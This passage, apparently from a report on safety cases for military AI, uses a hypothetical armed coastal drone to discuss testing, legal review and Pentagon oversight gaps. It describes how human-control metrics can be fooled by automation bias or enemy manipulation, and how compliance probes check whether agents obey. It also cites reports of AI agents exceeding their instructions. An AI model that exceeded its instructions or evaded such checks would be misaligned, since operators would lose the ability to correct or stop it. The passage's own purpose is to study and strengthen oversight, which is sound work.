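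More seriously, the agreement measure gives a perfect score to an officer who simply copies the agent's confidence, because it finds no gap between the officer's confidence and the agent's. Automation bias would therefore raise the measured quality of human control even when the officer exercised none. To prevent this, the officer would need to record a judgement before seeing the agent's assessment.

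Sahoo acknowledges that the measures need calibration with real data and that researchers must evaluate the load on operators. In the example, eight drones each report their state every 15 minutes, so the commander receives 32 reports an hour. If each took two minutes to confirm, an hour's reports would take 64 minutes. An enemy could also deliberately lower the scores to push the drones into a restricted mode, much as jamming can lock the coastal drone's missiles. Sahoo suggests varying the thresholds at random and keeping them secret, which would make such attacks harder to plan but the drones harder for their own operators to predict.

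One part of the framework, which could be useful on its own, sends agents small, harmless corrections that look like ordinary orders and checks whether they comply. The coastal team could order the drone to turn a spare camera by ten degrees a few times each watch. If the drone failed to comply, the team would have good reason to lock the missiles. Compliance would be weaker evidence, because a system that obeys an order to turn a camera may still mishandle an order to abandon a target.

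## Testing, approving and revising the safety case

Ordering the drone to turn a spare camera tests whether it obeys one kind of command. The coastal watch's safety case contains many other claims, and most need a different kind of test.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

| Claim | Suitable evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The gate's rules give the right verdict for every combination of facts | A proof, or a check of all 243 combinations | Whether the facts are true |
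| The drone enters the right fallback state in time | Fault injection, in which engineers cause the fault on purpose | Faults that nobody thought of |
| The classifier recognises local boats | Representative trials at sea, in the mission's light and weather | Boats and tricks that the trials did not include |
| Officers reject wrong recommendations | Exercises with planted errors | How officers behave outside an exercise |
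| The people and systems work together | Tests of the whole mission thread | How often rare failures occur |

The fallback specification for the coastal drone has five triggers and four phases, which makes 20 cases for fault injection. Engineers would, for example, cut the link, blur the camera picture or stop the gate's processor while the drone carries a dummy missile. Two faults can happen together, since one jammer may block both the satellite link and satellite navigation, and the ten possible pairs of triggers add 40 cases across the four phases. Ten runs of each case make 600 runs, or 50 hours in a simulator at five minutes per run. The faults should occur at random moments, because a link that drops half a second after the officer approves a target is a much harder test than one that drops while the drone is cruising. Engineers should repeat some of the runs on the real drone in case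 the simulator and the drone's software share a wrong assumption.

Planted errors have to be rare in exercises for officers, because if half of the labels are wrong, officers soon distrust them all and catch more errors than they would on a real watch. With one planted error per three-hour watch, it takes 300 hours of officers' time to see how they handle 100 errors.

Whole-thread tests connect everything, including both officers, the real link, the 07:00 handover and a warship that receives the drone's labels. Such a test could reveal that the ranking software treats small boats as suspicious because they have no transmitter. But whole-thread tests are expensive, so there will be too few to measure how often something goes wrong.

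### The rule of three

Suppose the gate and the officer's screen show the same rules after every one of *n* rehearsed handovers. If each handover had a chance *p* of failing, and the rehearsals were independent, the chance of seeing no failures would be:

*(1 − p)^n*

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. For small *p*, the expression is close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so:

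*upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It explains why 50 perfect rehearsals still left a possible failure rate of nearly 6%. To support a claim that fewer than one handover in 1,000 fails, the team needs about 3,000 rehearsals without a failure. The coastal watch has one handover a day, so collecting that many from real watches would take more than eight years. The rule slightly overstates the failure bound for small samples. For ten perfect whole-thread tests, it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

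If one rehearsal fails, the bound rises to about 4.7 ÷ *n*, and the same claim needs about 4,700 rehearsals. If the engineers then repair the software, the earlier successes belong to a different version, so strictly the count starts again. Testing more versions also makes a lucky pass more likely. If ten versions each fail once in 1,000 handovers, each has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 rehearsals without a failure, and there is a 40% chance that at least one does. The safety case should therefore list the versions that failed as well as the one that passed.

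The bound means that a system with a higher failure rate would have passed less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the failure rate is lower, so somebody with good reason to doubt the software beforehand should still doubt it a little. A trial counts only if the system could have failed in it. Launch requests at 5.04 km from the shore test the gate's distance rule, but 3,000 requests at 30 km would hardly test it.

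### Trials that share a morning, and an enemy who adapts

Suppose testers film 3,000 boats for the classifier, 100 on each of 30 mornings. Boats filmed on the same morning share the light, the sea and probably the type of fishing. If *m* is the number of boats per morning, and *r* measures how alike the results from one morning are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, a common approximation is:

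*effective number of trials = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)r]*

With *r* at 0.1, the 3,000 trials count as only about 275 independent trials, and a perfect score gives an upper bound of 1.1% instead of 0.1%. If the testers film ten boats on each of 300 mornings, the same 3,000 trials count as about 1,580, and the bound is 0.19%. Extra mornings therefore help much more than extra boats. Simulator runs can be worse than either, because a simulator that draws every wake wrongly will repeat that mistake in thousands of runs.

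These calculations also assume that future boats will resemble those in the trials, but the enemy will try to make them different. Suppose the classifier labels any boat harmless if nets hang over its bow, and one boat in 10,000 normally looks like that. The chance that 3,000 trials include no such boat is 74%. If minelayers discover the weakness and hang nets over their bows, the classifier will miss every one of their boats.

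A red team, which plays the enemy and looks for weaknesses, is the right tool for this, but its results aren't failure rates. If the team finds the trick with the nets in two days, the classifier isn't ready, but a month without findings doesn't show that it is, because a team with different skills, more access or more time might still find a weakness.

In *Urgent Operational Requirements*, the Australian defence scientists Cant and Mahony (2011) quote Charles Haddon-Cave's warning from the Nimrod review that numerical probabilities can give "the illusion and comfort of accuracy". He wanted engineers to rely on judgement instead. The rule of three is still useful for rejecting claims, since 50 rehearsals cannot support a claimed failure rate of one in a million, whatever the engineers' judgement.

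### Legal review and the signature

Lawyers need much of the same evidence. Article 36 of the first 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews new weapons under its own rules. The reviewer asks whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether the weapon causes needless suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a military objective and limit its effects. The review covers the weapon's normal use, so it cannot settle whether a particular attack is proportionate.

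The coastal drone's missile would probably be easy to approve by itself. The classifier is harder to approve, because the lawyer has to know how often the drone and its officer would choose the wrong boat in these waters. If the lawyer's approval requires an officer to select each target, that requirement belongs in the operating envelope. Whether a decision-support system counts as a means or method of warfare is disputed. A cautious government would review it anyway, since its ranking of boats affects which ones officers attack.

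The accepting officers then have to decide whether to sign for the residual risk. For the misidentified fishing boat, the hazard log rates the risk High, with an "occasional" probability over 90 watches. Under the illustrative error rates given earlier, the risk depends heavily on whether the two sensors' false alarms are independent. If they are fully independent, the system produces about one false hostile label in 83 watches, and officers who reject nine in ten false labels would have about a 10% chance of approving an attack on a harmless boat during 90 watches. If the second sensor repeats half of the first sensor's false alarms, the same officers would approve about five such attacks over the same period.

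It would be wrong to call five "occasional", so the accepting officers should ask for evidence that the sensors make different mistakes before they sign. The statement they sign should give the estimate, the assumption behind it, the period it covers and the date it lapses. It should also record any disagreement from the testers or lawyers.

An officer who signs a safety case could not easily plead later that the AI was unpredictable. Blycha and colleagues argue that unpredictable conduct is now part of the foreseeable risk, because published incidents have shown AI agents exceeding their instructions. They think no responsible official could authorise an agent without a way to limit and revoke its authority. Their argument relies on civil negligence law, which courts are reluctant to apply to combat decisions, but it still seems to set the right standard for signing a safety case.

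### What should reopen the case

Cant and Mahony divide military purchases into new systems, modifications to systems in service, and old systems in a new operational context. A modification or a new context should reopen the safety case, and the Nimrod had both at once. During the Falklands War of 1982, the Royal Air Force urgently needed the aircraft to fly for longer, so engineers fitted it for air-to-air refuelling. Pipes that crews had used only on the ground then carried fuel in flight, close to a hot duct. Engineers revised the design in 1989, but the danger remained until the fire in 2006. The Royal Air Force would probably have retired the aircraft by then if its replacement had not been late.

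For the coastal watch, the events that reopen the case might be these:

| Event | Evidence that may no longer hold | Work before armed watches resume |
|---|---|---|
| New classifier version | All results about labels | Fresh sea trials; new exercises, because officers know the old version's mistakes |
| New ROE | The check of the gate's rules; officers' training | Another check of every combination; sample cases for the commander; a rehearsed handover |
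| New theatre | Everything that depends on local boats, weather or jamming | Full sea trials; talks with local mariners; a new legal review if the expected use has changed |
| New sensor | Labels, and the independence of the two sensors | Trials that look for errors the sensors share |
| New enemy tactic | The resemblance between the trials and the mission | Red-team trials of the tactic |
| Incident or near miss | Any claim that it contradicts | An investigation; a search of old logs for similar cases |

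The team can avoid repeating every test after a change if the case records which results depend on which component. For example, a new classifier does not affect the check of the gate's rules. Without such a record, each change means redoing all the tests, and a busy team may redo none of them. If the supplier issues a new version every two weeks and the trials take four, the case never describes the software in use, so the coalition might keep one version for all 90 watches. Stored video makes retesting cheaper, but engineers who adjust each version until it passes the same video will learn less and less from it, so some of the video should be withheld from them.

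Someone also has to notice when a triggering event has happened. On a normal watch, the classifier labels about 12 vessels "unknown". If such cases arise independently, 25 or more would occur on fewer than one watch in 1,000, so a count of 25 is a good reason to look for decoys or a new type of boat. Nets over the bow would not raise the count, because the classifier would confidently mislabel those vessels. To catch that error, the team has to compare labels with what patrol boats find when they inspect vessels.

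### The study of ten Pentagon projects

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) study of ten projects, mentioned earlier, gives some idea of whether real projects do this work. The Pentagon calls its approach to safe and trustworthy AI "Responsible AI". A 2021 memo defined six tenets, and a 2022 plan turned them into 64 lines of effort, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. A central office provides guidance, and the armed services and defence agencies carry it out.

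The ten respondents came from five armed services, three agencies and two commands, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on the study. Each answered for one project between June and August 2025. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives these results:

| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Risks in operation | 6 had identified some; 4 had not |
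| Requirements | 4 said that none matched the Responsible AI tenets |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | 7 expected it; 3 did not know |
| Oversight bodies | 9 had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | 7 had taken steps to set them up in guidance |

The six projects that had identified risks at least have the start of a hazard log. The four that had identified none are a greater concern, unless they were at an early stage or could do little harm. The four projects whose requirements did not match the tenets may not have broken any rule. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR in a story carried by KJZZ that the tenets come from a memo rather than a department instruction.

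Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the central office had filled only three of its ten authorised Responsible AI posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 lines of effort remained incomplete in April. A working council meant to help the services solve problems together did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four organisations said that during this gap they had faced difficulties that cooperation could have eased. The watchdog recommended a charter for the council and action on staffing. The Pentagon agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October, according to KJZZ.

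These vacancies leave project teams with fewer experts to ask, though they do not show that any weapon went untested, since the services run their own projects. Bot Mutiny reports that, in the survey, the Marine Corps said Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, and the Air Force complained that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency. A tester who cannot find out what data a supplier used has to rely more on trials.

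The Pentagon had 378 reported AI projects in February 2026, and officials thought the true number was higher. The ten surveyed were not a random sample, and the watchdog warned against generalising from them. Even if they had been random, three "don't know" answers would be compatible with anything from about 7% to 65% of all projects, at 95% confidence. The survey can establish that some projects have these gaps, but an official's not knowing about monitoring doesn't prove that nobody will do it. The survey also took place before the Pentagon's strategy of January 2026, which put more emphasis on speed, so it cannot show how that strategy has affected testing.

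### How quickly to field

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in January that moving too slowly on military AI endangers the United States more than "imperfect alignment" does. Armed forces have long made a version of this argument for particular equipment. Britain's "urgent operational requirements" cover gaps that a current or imminent operation has exposed and that normal purchasing would fill too late. Cant and Mahony cite a British official who said that about 1,600 such requirements had produced 700 items of new equipment, often in less than six months. The equipment included protected patrol vehicles for Iraq and Afghanistan, where waiting for a perfect vehicle would have left soldiers exposed to roadside bombs in worse ones.

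Cant and Mahony accept that urgency justifies more risk of some kinds. If a project fails, the force is left with a capability gap it already had, so trying quickly makes sense. A short project with a fixed budget also has little room to overspend. But urgency does not limit how many people a new system might kill. They conclude that a rational choice still needs a safety case, and that safety work has to speed up along with everything else.

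In the coastal watch example, suppose mines kill two people a month and the armed drone would prevent one of those deaths. A month's delay for sea trials would then mean one more death. If the untested drone had a 20% chance each month of killing a three-person fishing crew, using it at once would cause an average of 0.6 deaths a month while preventing one. If the chance were 50%, it would cause 1.5. Only testing can show which probability is closer to the truth. Meanwhile, the coalition could fly the drone unarmed and warn ships about the minelayers it sees. If this prevented 0.8 deaths a month, it would be better than either waiting or arming an untested drone, as long as no warship fired based on the drone's labels.

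The sums also treat saving a ferry passenger's life as making up for a fisherman's death, although nobody consulted the fishermen. In *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a collection for the Australian Army, Assaad, Dorsey and Renic object that calls to speed up innovation and compress regulation leave out who will be harmed, and point out that in war it is too often innocent people.

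Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have loosened the meanings of established terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming", so that tests of what a model can do seem to meet safety standards when they do not. Military and nuclear engineers traditionally compared a system's risk with a threshold that society had accepted. Khlaaf and Myers West think technical experts should estimate the risk, and elected representatives and regulators should decide how much of it to tolerate. They also reject average human performance as the threshold, because AI fails in ways that differ unpredictably from people's. They disagree here with Ronald Arkin, who would accept imperfect robots if they obeyed the laws of war better than soldiers do.

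If the government had to set a threshold, the accepting officers for the coastal watch could check their estimate against it instead of deciding for themselves what is tolerable. Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who pioneered risk analysis for nuclear power, suggested an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. If 500 people fish off this coast, that allows one death in 20 years, and a missile that killed a crew of three would use up 60 years' allowance. Starr's limit was for a peacetime industry, and a government at war might choose a much higher one.

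Older methods are not sufficient, because nobody can analyse a neural network's code in the way the Pentagon's safety standard requires. Red-teaming provides some of the best evidence of how a system will perform against an enemy who adapts, but a red team's failure to find problems does not establish that the failure rate is low.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as urgent. Mines off a coast are a current threat, and the need for a drone ends when the minelaying does, whereas a race with China has no such end. Khlaaf and Myers West call the arms-race premise unsubstantiated. Even if it were true, it would make every project urgent indefinitely. The British official quoted by Cant and Mahony ruled out urgent procedures for nuclear submarines, which take years to build and have to last. An AI system that many missions will use for years is more like a submarine than a patrol vehicle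 in this respect. If commanders field something early, the approval should have an expiry date. Otherwise, a wartime fix could stay in service for decades, as the Nimrod's did.

Better testing need not slow fielding. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* covers another GAO report, which compared Pentagon policy with the practices of companies that bring complex products to market quickly. Those companies involve testers early, test repeatedly during development and keep asking users for feedback. The Pentagon's policies for its most expensive weapon programmes largely did not reflect these practices. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the report's 13 recommendations and partly accepted five. The Navy rejected one, about a formal role for users in test plans, saying its policy already required enough collaboration. An early test could reveal the problem with boats hauling pots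 while there is still time to retrain the classifier, whereas a test in the last week can only delay the drone or produce another caveat.

### Who answers for the risk in Australia

Australia's rules for urgent purchases are unusually clear about who may accept a risk. Under the 2008 instruction that Cant and Mahony describe, the prime minister approves each rapid acquisition. If there is no time for the normal process, only the government, the chief of the defence force or the head of a service may accept the resulting risk. However, the instruction lets technical regulators decide how much regulation to apply in the time available, so whoever accepts the risk may have only a brief investigation to rely on.

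Australia's military AI policy of March 2026 seems less definite. Assaad and Goussac (2026), in *Australia’s new military AI policy comes at a crucial time*, write that it draws on the policies of Australia's closest allies but reads more like a statement of intent. If so, it will need detailed rules on which tests project teams should run and who can reject the results.

Since then, the defence department has appointed a chief AI officer, Chris Crozier. About three months into the job, he told a parliamentary committee that there had been an "absolute acceleration" in the department's use of AI. The department's secretary and the chief of the defence force appointed him directly, according to iTnews' *Defence declares "absolute acceleration" in its AI adoption*. GAO reports that the Pentagon, by contrast, moved its chief AI officer in August 2025 from under the deputy secretary to under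 the official in charge of research and engineering.

Direct access to top leadership makes it easier to stop a bad project, but the American office is responsible for both spreading AI and overseeing its responsible use. Crozier is also chief information officer. Somebody whose success depends on adoption is badly placed to accept risk on behalf of fishermen. That decision should stay with operational commanders who can refuse the system, as it does on the coastal watch.

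Joint development with allies makes responsibility harder to assign. Assaad and colleagues raise this problem for AUKUS, Australia's defence partnership with Britain and the United States. Arden and Borrin would face it the first time Arden's engineers updated the classifier, since Borrin's officer would have signed for the old version. The two countries could require both signatures before anyone installs a new version, but Borrin could then delay an urgent repair. The agreement should therefore also let either country lock the missiles without the other's consent.
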